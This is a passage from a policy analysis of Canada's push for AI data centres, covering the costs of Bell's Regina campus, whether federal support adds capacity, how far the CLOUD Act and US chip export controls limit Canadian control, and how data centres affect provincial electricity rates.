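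Bibic gave a similar total for the first stage, telling BNN Bloomberg that Bell's spending and the tenants' hardware would come to nearly $12 billion.

| What the figure covers | Total cost | Capacity | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, Bell's spending only | $1.7 billion | 300 MW | $5.7 million |
| First stage, with tenants' hardware | About $12 billion | 300 MW | $40 million |
| Full campus, with hardware and power generation | About $50 billion | 1,200 MW | $42 million |
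| Expansion only, by subtraction | About $38 billion | 900 MW | $42 million |

On a like-for-like basis, then, the two stages cost almost the same. The gas plant could explain the extra $2 million per megawatt, but the totals are too rounded to be sure. Bell's own tax estimate supports counting the $50 billion over the whole campus. It expects $3 billion in provincial sales tax, which is what Saskatchewan's 6 per cent rate would raise on $50 billion. (Bell attributes the $3 billion to the "initial build", but 6 per cent of $12 billion is only $720 million.)

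Bell's share of the first stage still looks cheap. Hemmadi reports that ISED estimates an AI data centre can cost up to $33.5 million per megawatt, with nearly two-thirds going to computing equipment. That leaves roughly $12 million per megawatt for everything else, about twice what Bell is spending. Bell attributes some of its savings to standard designs and prefabricated parts. It also told Hemmadi that individual projects are hard to compare with averages.

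The tenants would own most of the investment in both stages. About $10 billion of the first $12 billion, which the province described as "economic value", is hardware. Beveridge notes that Cerebras and CoreWeave would take that value with them if they moved out.

### Microsoft, Meta and Capital Power

Microsoft announced in December 2025, the month before the call opened, that it would spend more than $7.5 billion in Canada over the next two years, as part of $19 billion planned for 2023 to 2027. If Microsoft spent all $7.5 billion on AI data centres, it would pay for about 190 MW at $40 million per megawatt.

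Microsoft can pay for the expansion itself and knows it will use the capacity, so it doesn't have to wait for a lender or a tenant. But its commitment is a spending plan, which it can slow down or redirect if demand changes. Meta has gone further, since its Alberta campus is already under construction.

The newest case is Capital Power, an Edmonton-based electricity producer, which reached a data centre deal near the city in December 2026. The deal, only days old, shows that private companies are still pursuing large projects in Alberta, but it is weak evidence that a particular data centre will open. The steel frames at Bell's site in Sherwood are much stronger evidence.

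Large companies can build in Canada when they have power and either need the compute themselves or have a tenant who does. Microsoft and Meta don't need a federal guarantee because they will use their own data centres.

### Who gets to use them

Bell has promised to reserve a "significant" part of the Regina site's capacity for sovereign computing, meaning work for Canadian governments, researchers and companies whose data has to stay in the country. Yet Bibic told BNN Bloomberg that Cerebras and CoreWeave had taken all 300 MW. Both statements could be true if Bell bought computing time back from its tenants and resold it, which a Bell spokesperson told Hemmadi it might do with some of Cerebras's capacity. Beveridge observes that no public document gives the amount reserved for Canadian users.

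The size of the promise matters little to Bell's finances, because Bell would earn its 20 per cent return even if no Canadian start-up used the site. BCE presented sovereign workloads as income on top of the $500 million a year. When an analyst asked about them in August, Bibic called them "probably a kind of midterm upside" because such customers take a long time to sign. In the meantime, he said, Bell was concentrating on selling the capacity it had.

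Bell's other AI data centres are much smaller but follow the same pattern. By August, Bell had contracts for about 335 MW across the country, of which Cerebras, CoreWeave and Groq accounted for at least 307 MW, or 92 per cent. The main Canadian exception is Buzz HPC, a Vancouver cloud company that rents 5 MW from Bell in Manitoba and 6.5 MW in Merritt, British Columbia. Bell and Buzz are roughly doubling the Merritt site to supply Cohere.

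Foreign tenants can have Canadian customers. CoreWeave supplies Microsoft and OpenAI, which have many users in Canada, so a Toronto company might unknowingly use a GPU in Regina. But it would be limited to the services those companies chose to sell. A start-up that wants to train its own model needs a provider that will rent it GPUs directly.

Bell had a clear reason to choose the tenants it did. It would have needed 300 start-ups at 1 MW each to fill the site.

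### Does federal support add anything?

Economists say a subsidy has additionality if it causes something that would not have happened without it. One could conclude from Bell's project that support for large data centres has little additionality, because Bell found customers, power and money before Ottawa had chosen anyone. If the government had guaranteed the rent, taxpayers would have taken on risk for the same 300 MW.

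The other conclusion is that the market builds mainly for large foreign tenants, and federal support can change who is served. When the Government of Canada announced its work with Telus, it said it aimed to get large commercial data centres built and to provide more compute for "the broader domestic innovation ecosystem". Bell's project weakens the case for spending federal money on the first aim, but it isn't evidence that the market will achieve the second without federal support.

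CoreWeave's data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, has Cohere as its main user, and the federal government helped pay for Cohere's computing there. CoreWeave is also expanding in Regina without announced federal support, and it has not named a main Canadian user there. Federal money plausibly explains why the Cambridge site has a main Canadian user, though two sites are too few to establish this. Cohere has since arranged to get compute in Merritt, apparently without federal help, so a well-funded Canadian AI company can sometimes compete for space on its own.

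A few hundred megawatts of new capacity near Regina won't noticeably lower the price for a start-up in Toronto. Supporters of a free market could argue that any new capacity helps Canadians, because more supply lowers prices in the long run and across the whole market. But Canada is a small part of that market, and developers are selling capacity years ahead. Cerebras alone has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW, more than twice Bell's entire contracted capacity.

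If power is the limiting factor, federal support might not add any capacity. A foreign company would otherwise have rented each megawatt reserved for a Canadian one. The government would then be paying for Canadian access rather than new capacity, which isn't necessarily a waste, but it should judge the price on that basis.

The government might be able to get that access fairly cheaply through a landlord like Bell. Space and power for 20 MW would cost about $33 million a year at Bell's average rent, compared with $200 million a year for 20 MW of compute in the earlier example. A Canadian cloud company such as Buzz could supply the GPUs, and the government could guarantee the company's rent. The company would then bear the risk of falling chip prices, so it would still need reliable customers or a lot of money.

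Two other arguments for federal support, jobs and readiness, look weak. Bell expects about 80 permanent positions at its 300 MW site, compared with the 525 reported for Telus's planned 151 MW. Telus might have needed more people because it would sell compute itself, but 13 times as many per megawatt is a large difference. On readiness, competitors complained to Hemmadi that Ottawa had chosen Telus before the company had secured all its power. The most advanced projects are safer choices, but they are also the most likely to go ahead without support.

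On present evidence, strong companies with large tenants don't need federal help to build data centres in Canada. Small Canadian companies probably do need help to reserve much space in them. The case for federal support therefore depends on how much capacity the government can secure for small companies, and on what terms, rather than on total megawatts.

### Evidence that would settle the question

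Every applicant has told ISED how its project would proceed without federal money. Their actions after the government rejects their proposals or doesn't respond will be more informative.

With 160 proposals and one announced selection, there should be plenty of projects to compare. Those that ISED nearly chose would be the most useful, because weak proposals might fail with or without federal support.

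| What happens to similar projects without federal support | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They open on time and sell much of their capacity to Canadian firms | Support adds little |
| They open on time and rent almost entirely to foreign firms | Support could change who is served |
| They stall for lack of customers or financing | Support could also add capacity |
| They stall for lack of power | Federal guarantees would not solve the main problem |

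Outsiders can't make this comparison without a list of the projects and their sizes. The only total so far comes from Hemmadi, who reports that the 160 proposals would together add 850 MW by 2030. That averages about 5 MW each, which is puzzling because the call was for sites of more than 100 MW. The figure may cover only some of the proposals, or only the phases due to open by then. If it covers all the proposals in full, Bell's first stage alone equals more than a third of the capacity the call would deliver this decade.

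The government would also need to know who uses each data centre, how much they use in megawatts or GPU hours, and what they pay. A tenant's nationality is only a rough guide to who uses the site. Bell could provide a good test by publishing, a year after the Regina site opens, how much of it has been sold to Canadian customers. Ottawa could require the same figure from any company it supports.

The Vancouver projects may provide an answer sooner. Westbank says it will go ahead without Telus and has found Canadian partners. If it finances both sites privately and rents them to Canadian users, that will be better evidence that federal help isn't needed than anything Bell has done in Regina.

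## How much control would Canada have over these data centres?

Canada would have firm control over the land, buildings and power, and very little over the supply of chips. Its control over the computers and the data on them would depend mostly on who runs them. Telus would run the computers in its own data centres, while Bell's two American tenants would run those in Regina.

### Six kinds of control

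People who argue about sovereign compute often have different worries. Some fear that a foreign government will read Canadian data. Others fear that someone abroad will cut off a service Canadians rely on, or that foreign customers will take all the capacity. A rule that prevents one of these problems may do nothing to prevent the others.

| Kind of control | What it protects against | What ISED asked in January | Telus in British Columbia | Bell in Regina |
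|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the site | A foreign owner closing or selling it | Whether a Canadian-controlled organisation would have majority control | Canadian-controlled | Bell owns the building, cooling and fibre |
| Location of data | Data moving beyond the reach of Canadian courts | Whether all data would be "domiciled" in Canada | Site in Canada | Site in Canada, but the tenants' terms for data are not public |
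| Daily operation | Foreign staff reading data or stopping the service | Who would control or have access to the facility and its data | Canadian teams | Bell runs the building, and the tenants run their computers |
| Governing law | Orders from foreign courts | Nothing directly, though it asked where any parent company was | Canadian law, with some exposure through US ties | Canadian law, plus US law for both tenants |
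| Chips and software | Loss of new chips, repairs and updates | The full technology stack and any Canadian vendors | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs and Cerebras chips |
| Choice of tenants | Canadians being unable to get compute | The intended clients and tenants | Telus sells the compute itself | Two US companies have rented all 300 MW |

The Telus column relies largely on the company's own assurances. BetaKit reports that Telus promised that oversight, management, technical support and incident response would be "strictly handled by Canadian teams". Telus made that promise for three sites but is keeping only Kamloops.

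Ownership is fairly easy to check. Bell and Telus have an advantage because federal telecom law limits foreign ownership of large carriers, so an American company can't simply buy either one. That limit doesn't apply to a property developer such as Westbank.

Locating a data centre in Canada gives less protection than Canadian ownership or operation, but it still helps. Richardson, Yi and colleagues explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) that governments can usually claim authority over what happens on their own territory. A Canadian judge could order CoreWeave to preserve records in Regina, and Parliament could pass rules for the site. Neither would be easy to enforce on a data centre in Virginia.

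Control of daily operations would matter most in an emergency, because whoever holds the administrators' passwords can read data, lock out a customer or keep a service running. Owning the building gives Canada a way to stop the computers but not to use them. Bell, for example, could cut the power in Regina, but it couldn't run the tenants' computers without their passwords and software.

Customers can gain some control themselves by encrypting their data. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* lists control of the encryption keys as one condition for a sovereign cloud. Encryption works well for stored files, because an operator without the key can only hand over unreadable data. It works less well for AI, because a GPU normally has to decrypt data before processing it. Newer Nvidia GPUs can hide data from the operator while processing it, but the customer then has to trust Nvidia's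 design.

ISED didn't say which of these kinds of control a project had to have. It was more specific in November 2026, when it changed the rules of the AI Compute Access Fund. A provider now counts as sovereign if it is incorporated in Canada, has "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", runs its computing infrastructure in Canada, and processes and stores data there. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, lists these conditions in his December post *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) and notes that ISED hasn't defined the standard for decision-making.

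*Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary could previously earn the fund's full two-thirds subsidy by keeping its machines and data in Canada. The new definition changes that, but an ISED spokesperson told McIntyre that it applies strictly to the fund. A company selected under the January call doesn't have to meet it unless the government writes it into their agreement.

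Bell's data centre shows how hard the definition could be to apply. A start-up that rented GPUs from CoreWeave in Regina could get a subsidy of at most 50 per cent. If it instead bought computing time that Bell had bought from Cerebras, the seller would be Canadian-owned, but an American company would still run the machines. It isn't clear whether the start-up would then get 80 per cent.

### What the CLOUD Act says

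Most of the argument about foreign courts concerns the CLOUD Act, a US law that Congress passed in 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails it stored in Ireland. The law's main provision, section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires providers of electronic communication or "remote computing" services to disclose customers' communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "within or outside of the United States".

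Storing data in Canada therefore doesn't by itself protect it from US authorities. But they can use the act only with a valid order, and only for data controlled by a provider under US jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* also requires them to get a warrant for the contents of messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less.

Critics often overstate the law's reach. *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026), published on a website that campaigns against large data centres, wrongly states that "any company with U.S. operations" can be compelled to turn over data.

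First, doing some business in the United States doesn't put everything a company does under US jurisdiction. Global Data Review (2019) explains that US courts have general jurisdiction over companies incorporated or headquartered in the country, and can hear any kind of case against those companies. The courts may have specific jurisdiction over other companies that have enough "minimum contacts" with the United States, but only in cases that arise from those contacts.

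If a Toronto cloud company had a sales office in Chicago, a US court might well order it to produce records about a customer there. The court would have a much weaker basis for demanding the files of a Halifax hospital that had never dealt with the Chicago office. Cases between these two would depend on their facts.

The second mistake is to ignore who controls the data. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a law journal article that Peter Swire of Georgia Tech co-wrote, describes control rather than location as the determining factor under the act. If staff at the Chicago sales office can't access the servers in Toronto and have no right to demand the files, the office may have nothing to produce.

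The US government reads the act this way too. The U.S. Department of Justice's white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* limits the duty to "providers subject to U.S. jurisdiction". Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* adds that, in the department's view, the act did not extend US jurisdiction to any new companies.

Canadian ownership doesn't make a company immune either. Geist points out that a Canadian company with enough links to the United States can receive an order just as Amazon can. BLG writes that a company wholly owned and managed in Canada will generally fall outside the act. The two statements are compatible, since a company can be entirely Canadian-owned and still do a lot of business in the United States.

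### A US tenant in a Canadian building

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company owns a data centre in Manitoba and rents it to a New Jersey cloud company, which brings its own GPUs. A Toronto insurer rents some of the GPUs and stores its claims files in the data centre to train a model. US prosecutors investigating a fraud ring believe that recent messages in those files are evidence.

1. The prosecutors get a warrant from a US judge.
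2. They serve it on the cloud company in New Jersey. It has its headquarters there, so it is plainly under US jurisdiction.
3. The cloud company's staff can open the files, which are on its own servers. The files are in its possession even though the servers are in Manitoba.
4. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order because it conflicts with Canadian law. According to Inside Privacy, the Justice Department expects judges to weigh the interests of both countries.
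5. If the company loses, it has to hand over the files or face penalties in the United States.

The building's Canadian owner plays no part in this and may never hear about it. Serving the warrant on the owner wouldn't help the prosecutors either, because a landlord that can't log in to its tenant's servers has no files to give them.

The result changes when someone else runs the computers:

| Who runs the computers | Under US jurisdiction? | Could a US court order disclosure? |
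|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company | Yes | Yes |
| The Canadian subsidiary of a US company | The parent is | Probably, if the parent has enough control over the subsidiary and the data |
| A Canadian telecom with US business | Perhaps, depending on its US ties and the case | Uncertain |
| A Canadian company with no US business | Generally not | Generally not |

By this test, the Regina data centre is exposed to US authority. *Formal Request for Designation* (2026), a letter in which a member of the George Gordon First Nation asked for a federal review of Bell's project, makes the same objection, that US authorities can reach the data because the tenants, Cerebras and CoreWeave, are American. This is true of data those companies control, but the letter goes too far in claiming that Canadian courts and Parliament will have "no jurisdiction" over the most sensitive data there. Both countries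 could claim authority over it, and the tenants might receive conflicting orders.

Canada also claims legal authority over data held by foreign companies. *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2025) describes how the RCMP sought data held by OVHcloud, a French company, and a Canadian judge upheld the demand because the company had a presence in Canada.

It is harder to say how often this happens to Canadians. The law firm Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* states that there are "no documented cases" of foreign authorities accessing Canadian enterprises' data in cloud services. In a November 2025 briefing that Shannon quotes, Microsoft told the federal government that requests involving foreign enterprise data made up 0.008 per cent of all the law enforcement requests it received, and that none involved Canadian businesses or governments.

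These are reasons to think such orders are rare, but courts can forbid a provider from telling its customer about one, so some cases could remain secret. Past practice is also a poor guide if the worry is that a future US government will behave differently. A defence department might reject a risk that an insurer could reasonably accept.

### Telus, Bell and Google Cloud

Telus and Bell are in the most uncertain row of the table. Balsillie Papers (2026) contends that Rogers, BCE and Telus have "extensive US connections" that expose them to the CLOUD Act. BCE, for example, bought the US internet provider Ziply Fiber in 2025. American courts have authority over Ziply, but Ziply has no obvious access to the data of Canadian customers elsewhere in the group. These connections make a US order possible, but they don't give US prosecutors access to every file stored in Kamloops.

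The day after the May announcement, NDP leader Avi Lewis objected that Telus, though Canadian-owned, uses US companies such as Google Cloud to transfer and store data.

Whether that affects the AI data centres depends on which data Google has. Telus could keep its billing records with Google and still run customers' models only on its own computers. A US court could then get the billing records from Google, but not the models. Lewis would have a much stronger case if Telus also sent Google its backups, or logs of what customers typed. Telus could answer this question by publishing a list of the outside companies that handle data from its AI data centres, and the government could make this a condition of its support.

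Geist argues that the problem goes beyond Telus. Small Canadian companies can avoid US ties but lack the money and security expertise to compete with Amazon, while the large telecoms have both but also have US ties. This may be too pessimistic, because a large telecom could put its AI data centres in a separate Canadian company with its own managers and no US business. It would then have to keep the parent's American staff and suppliers away from the data.

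### Nvidia chips and US export controls

Even a company with no US business would need American chips. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU information. Switching from Nvidia to its main rival, AMD, wouldn't help, because AMD is American too.

Canadian data centres would also depend on Nvidia for software. Developers program its GPUs through CUDA, a set of tools that runs only on Nvidia's chips, and they have written a lot of code that relies on it. They can adapt that code to other chips, but this takes work, and the programs may run more slowly at first. Shannon calls building on this technology "a path to subservience".

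The US government can restrict this supply with export controls, under which companies need a licence to send certain goods or software abroad. It has aimed its strictest chip controls at China. If it turned them on Canada, or on one Canadian company, it could do several things to a data centre that was already running:

- refuse licences for more GPUs, leaving any later phases empty;
- block spare parts and repairs;
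- stop Nvidia from supplying new software, including security fixes.

Refusing a licence would not switch off the GPUs already installed. They would keep working with their existing software, unless the operator relied on a program whose subscription Nvidia stopped renewing. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, a site with 50,000 GPUs would still have about 38,700 after five years (50,000 × 0.95⁵). By then they would be several generations behind those used by competitors abroad, and probably missing important security fixes. The damage would be serious but slow, giving Canada a few years to find other suppliers or settle the dispute.

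An embargo would do much more harm to a data centre that hadn't received its chips than to one that had. The downtown Vancouver site is due to open in 2029. If the United States stopped exporting chips in 2028, the site's owner could have a finished building with power and cooling but no chips.

The US government can exert influence faster when a US company operates the computers. If it imposed sanctions on a Canadian customer, CoreWeave would have to stop serving that customer, and could cut off its access remotely from New Jersey within minutes. Richardson and colleagues argue that governments can regulate chips already installed abroad through the companies that operate data centres, which makes these companies a useful complement to export controls.

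The best argument for preferring Telus's model to Bell's is that the United States would have no simple way to stop existing chips run by a Canadian operator, although it could still cut off future ones. At Bell's Regina site, it could do both. Lukas Lhotsky, who runs Bell's AI consulting unit, told Hemmadi that Bell's partners in an alliance of Canadian AI companies promise to make sure "no one can turn Canada off". That promise is plausible where a Canadian company such as Buzz runs the computers, but not for the 300 MW that Cerebras and CoreWeave will run.

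### Federal money for Cohere's computing

Critics who doubt the government's commitment to sovereignty often point to the $240 million for Cohere's computing. Shannon concludes that the money "is ultimately going to CoreWeave".

Hemmadi's reporting on CoreWeave's data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, confirms the connection. Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure* identifies the $240 million as the first award from the federal money for private data centres.

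At the earlier hypothetical price of $10 million per megawatt per year, $240 million would rent 8 MW, or about 4,000 GPUs, for three years. CoreWeave would have spent most of what it received on equipment, much of it from Nvidia. As a way to support Canadian data centre companies, this was a poor use of the money.

The government still got some benefit, because Cohere, a Canadian company, trained its models on machines in Ontario and kept them. The models are probably worth more to Canada than the servers, and Cohere might otherwise have rented GPUs in the United States. According to Shannon, an internal ISED document suggests that CoreWeave got the work because its deal with Nvidia gave it "first access" to the newest GPUs. If so, the government accepted less control in return for better hardware.

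Cohere's later plans show that the arrangement wasn't permanent. It is now also getting compute from Buzz, in a building that Bell owns in Merritt. Relying on Nvidia makes a company less dependent on any one cloud provider, because the same software runs on different suppliers' Nvidia GPUs and the company can move between them fairly easily.

A small company that rents from CoreWeave today gets only the Access Fund's lower rate. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants Ottawa to apply similar rules to federal contracts. Its managing director, Vass Bednar, told McIntyre that the new definition was "the clearest definition we've seen".

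ISED also knew before the call that a Canadian location wouldn't guarantee Canadian customers. In an August 2025 presentation that Shannon obtained, the department mapped data centre proposals in Alberta and expected two of them to serve Canadian clients, while the rest "may primarily target U.S. clients". It still set no minimum share for Canadians in the call.

### Is partial control worth having?

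Solomon has described sovereignty in two ways that don't quite match. At the Telus announcement in May, he spoke of Canadian companies working under Canadian law, "free from the coercion of others". *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that he told a Montreal conference in September that sovereignty means partnerships with those who share Canada's values, not isolation. Fortin reports that he also stressed being able to choose where data is kept and which technologies Canada uses.

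The second description is more realistic. A data centre full of Nvidia chips can be less exposed to American coercion, but not free from it. Building every part at home would take Canada many years and a lot of money, and the result would probably be worse than what it can buy now.

The technical paper *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that partial control is enough. It divides AI infrastructure into layers, with physical equipment at the bottom, and argues that losing control of any layer weakens control of every layer above it. Chips are near the bottom, so one might conclude that Canadian ownership and staff are pointless as long as Nvidia makes the GPUs.

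Partial control is still worth something, because each threat works through a different layer. A US warrant served on a US cloud company would produce an insurer's files, but one served on Nvidia wouldn't, because selling the chip that processes the files doesn't give Nvidia access to them. Replacing the cloud company with a Canadian one removes that risk even if every chip stays American. The paper itself recommends investing in particular layers according to what could go wrong there, which makes sense only if partial control has value.

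Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities have also tried to measure sovereignty at three levels in their paper *AI Compute Sovereignty*: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. The measures of ownership and chip supply therefore don't apply to most countries.

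Telus would do well on territory and ownership but badly on chips. Bell's Regina site is harder to classify because the building is Canadian-owned but the computers inside are American-owned. Ownership of the computers matters more for the risks discussed here, so counting data centres by who owns the building would overstate Canada's control.

Richardson and colleagues looked at operators instead. They compiled public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and recorded who ran each one:

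| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 48% | 56% |
| Domestic companies (excluding Chinese) | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

American companies' share would range from 56 per cent if they ran none of the unidentified AI projects to 81 per cent if they ran all of them. The study is a rough guide, because it covers a sample of announced projects and investment is an imperfect measure of compute. But it supports the critics' main point that building data centres at home often leaves foreign companies in charge of them. It also suggests that a project in which a Canadian company runs its own GPUs would give Canada more control than most countries have over their AI data centres.

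*From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a paper by the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, argues that enforceable control matters more than domestic ownership or the location of servers, and that governments should first decide which systems need it. The second point is sensible, since a company making advertising images doesn't need the same protection as a military intelligence service. But ownership and control are harder to separate than ITIF suggests, because a contract that gives Canada control over an American provider can't cancel a US court's order to that provider.

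*Programmable Sovereignty* makes a better case for partial control, proposing that countries keep just enough compute of their own to make their dependence "reversible". For Canada, that could mean enough Canadian-run capacity to keep hospitals, tax systems and other essential services going if an American provider withdrew. The 20 MW that Telus plans in Kamloops might be a useful start, but only if those services had already tested their software there.

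Buying a "sovereign" product from a large US company is a weaker substitute. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that label. It found that these products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often only change the form of a country's dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the technological frontier may reasonably put fast adoption of AI ahead of sovereignty, a priority probably shared by Canadian companies that can't get GPUs at any price.

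Some of the missing protection would have to come from law rather than data centres. Geist proposes serious Canadian penalties for companies that hand over data in breach of Canadian law. A provider facing a US order could then show the American judge that obeying it would lead to penalties in Canada, which might persuade the judge to narrow the order. The proposal would cost taxpayers far less than a data centre and would also cover the data that Canadians keep with Amazon and Microsoft. However, the judge could still decide that the US interest was greater.

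The United States might also retaliate. Geist (2026) argues that Washington uses the CLOUD Act to claim access to data wherever it is, and trade policy to pressure countries that try to move their data out of reach. According to *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* (2026), the US government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers listed Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud as a concern for the first time. The two countries and Mexico were due to review their trade agreement that same year.

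## Where would the electricity and water come from, and who would bear the cost?

A 100 MW data centre, the call's minimum size, would use 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year if it ran constantly at full power (100 MW × 8,760 hours). The Government of British Columbia estimates that nearly 5,000 GWh a year is enough for 500,000 new homes, or about 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each. At that rate, the data centre would use as much electricity as about 88,000 homes.

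The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026) describes a government document that puts planned capacity at up to 20 GW. At full power, that would use as much electricity as 17.5 million homes, roughly as many as Canada has. Developers won't build most of it, but utilities have to decide which requests to take seriously before they know which projects will be built.

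Canada's constitution gives the provinces control over power generation within their borders, and in most provinces a government-owned utility runs the grid. The federal government regulates nuclear safety and emissions from power plants, but it can't order a provincial utility to connect a data centre, so a federal memorandum of understanding can't secure a connection.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

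Utilities usually set their rates by adding up their costs and dividing them among customers. A large new customer adds to the costs, but also helps pay for dams and power lines that already exist. Other customers' bills fall if it pays more than the costs it adds, and rise if it pays less.

Suppose a utility's other customers use 20 billion kWh a year, and a new 100 MW data centre pays 7 cents per kWh, or $61 million a year. These prices are invented.

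1. If the utility has power to spare, it only has to pay for extra fuel and upkeep, at 4 cents per kWh. The data centre covers this and contributes another $26 million to the utility's fixed costs.
2. If the utility has to buy power from new plants at 11 cents per kWh, it spends $96 million a year and is $35 million short. Other customers make up the difference, even though the data centre has paid its bill in full.
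3. If the data centre then closes, the utility may still owe $96 million a year under its contracts with the new plants. Reselling the power at 5 cents brings in $44 million, leaving a gap of $53 million.

| Situation | Effect on the utility's other customers | Effect on a home using 10,000 kWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spare power | $26 million gain | $13 less |
| New power plants | $35 million loss | $18 more |
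| New power plants, and the data centre closes | $53 million loss | $26 more |

One data centre would make little difference to a household here, but ten that needed new power plants would cost it about $175 a year. A promise to "pay for our own electricity" would not prevent this, because that estimate already includes the data centres' payments for their own electricity.

Utilities can protect other customers by charging data centres a higher price, making them pay for their own power lines, and requiring deposits or minimum payments in case they leave. Utilities can also ask data centres to use less power at busy times. The grid is built to meet the few hours of highest demand, so a data centre that shuts down some of its computers on the coldest evenings may not need a new power plant.

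### Getting power in five provinces

Provinces have adopted or proposed quite different protections. A developer who started looking for 100 MW of grid power in December 2026 would face these rules:

| Province | Could the project get grid power? |
|---|---|
| British Columbia | Not before the next bidding round, expected in early 2028 |
| Saskatchewan | No, it would have to supply its own |
| Alberta | Probably not before 2028, because two projects have taken the whole allowance |
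| Ontario | Under proposed rules, only if it met the province's requirements and paid its full costs |
| New Brunswick | Only if the project would benefit the electricity system and its customers |

British Columbia rations electricity for data centres. According to BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), BC Hydro can make up to 300 MW available to AI data centres between February 2026 and February 2028, plus any unused part of a separate 100 MW for conventional data centres. No single request can exceed 145 MW, and both limits halve for the following year.

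The federal call was for projects of more than 100 MW, so the 300 MW could supply only two of them, or three if conventional data centres leave enough of their share unused. A project could get around this limit by generating some of its own power.

Applicants had until March 9, 2026, to bid for power from BC Hydro and post security of $25,000 per megawatt, or $2.5 million for a 100 MW site. They also had to be willing to cut their demand on 24 hours' notice. BC Hydro considers its own costs, data sovereignty, and the benefits to communities, First Nations and the environment. The federal call had closed three weeks before the deadline, so a developer that wanted both federal support and provincial power had to bid for the power before ISED had chosen anyone.

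Before these rules, BC Hydro had to serve any customer that met its conditions. Now it doesn't have to serve data centres that aren't selected, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026). The province argues in the framework that AI and data centres often bring limited benefits compared with electrifying mines or gas plants. Those industries don't have to compete for power, while new cryptocurrency mines can't connect to BC Hydro's grid, Global News reports.

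BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* sets a mid-September target for notifying applicants. Telus had its 85 MW by May, so it probably got the power under the older first-come, first-served system. The Government of British Columbia (2026) kept that system open to projects that had already signed a study agreement or paid a deposit.

Telus planned to run its three sites on "98 percent renewable energy" from BC Hydro, according to BetaKit. This is an advantage over a site that burns gas, but Telus wouldn't be adding any renewable power, because BC Hydro's supply is already almost all hydroelectric. The province's newest group of wind farms won't start operating before 2032, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

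Telus also planned to send waste heat to district heating networks, which pipe hot water or steam to nearby buildings. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a 26 MW site could supply a lot of heat, though buildings need much less in summer. Telus expected this to reduce power demand in Vancouver, but it has since left both sites there, so the benefit now depends on Westbank and its new partners.

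### Did Bell's data centre raise rates in Saskatchewan?

SaskPower is refurbishing its coal plants at a cost of $2.6 billion, nearly three times the $900 million it estimated in late 2025. It has asked for rate increases of nearly 4 per cent in 2026 and again in 2027, which together would add about $12 to a monthly bill of $150. Beveridge, the consultant who criticised the Bell deal in Policy Options, writes that the province started the coal program partly to support Bell's data centre.

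In its application, SaskPower doesn't mention the data centre directly, but says the increases will help pay for several investments, including the coal plants. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for the province's public companies, says the coal decision made the Bell deal possible. If he's right, the province would have spent at least some of the money without Bell.

The dates weakly support this. Saskatchewan announced its energy strategy in October 2025, five months before Bell announced the data centre, though the two could have been talking by then. The first part of the site won't open until 2027, so its electricity use can't explain the 2026 increase, but spending to prepare for it could.

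Bell's 300 MW is also too small to account for the whole program. It equals 7.7 per cent of the province's record demand of 3,910 MW, according to Wealth Professional's *Bell to invest $1.7 billion in Saskatchewan AI data centre build*. The same share of the coal bill would be $200 million. Bell could be responsible for more if SaskPower would have retired a plant without the data centre, but only SaskPower's internal planning documents could show that.

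Harrison argues that a large new customer could help hold down future power costs. Borrowing $2.6 billion for the coal plants over 20 years at 5 per cent would cost about $210 million a year. If Bell paid 3 cents per kWh more than the cost of fuel and upkeep, it would contribute $79 million a year, or more than a third of that. Other customers would then probably be better off with Bell than without it, unless SaskPower had to build more to serve the site. If Bell's price covered only fuel and upkeep, it would contribute nothing toward the coal plants.

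The province hasn't published Bell's electricity rate, so nobody outside the deal can tell which is closer to the truth. It's fair to say the coal plants are helping to raise rates, but it isn't established that the data centre is.

Even if Bell pays a good price, the power it uses isn't available to the next mine or factory. BHP's Jansen potash mine will also need about 300 MW. Beveridge wants Saskatchewan to charge what scarce power is worth, using competitive bids as British Columbia does.

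Saskatchewan has since chosen a simpler protection. On August 27, 2026, Harrison said future data centres would have to "bring their own power" and pay for it. BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026) reports that more than 30 applications will fall under the new framework. Its headline may overstate the ownership rule, since Blakes' *Shaping data centre development* describes Canadian-owned companies as "preferred partners".

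### Alberta, Ontario and New Brunswick

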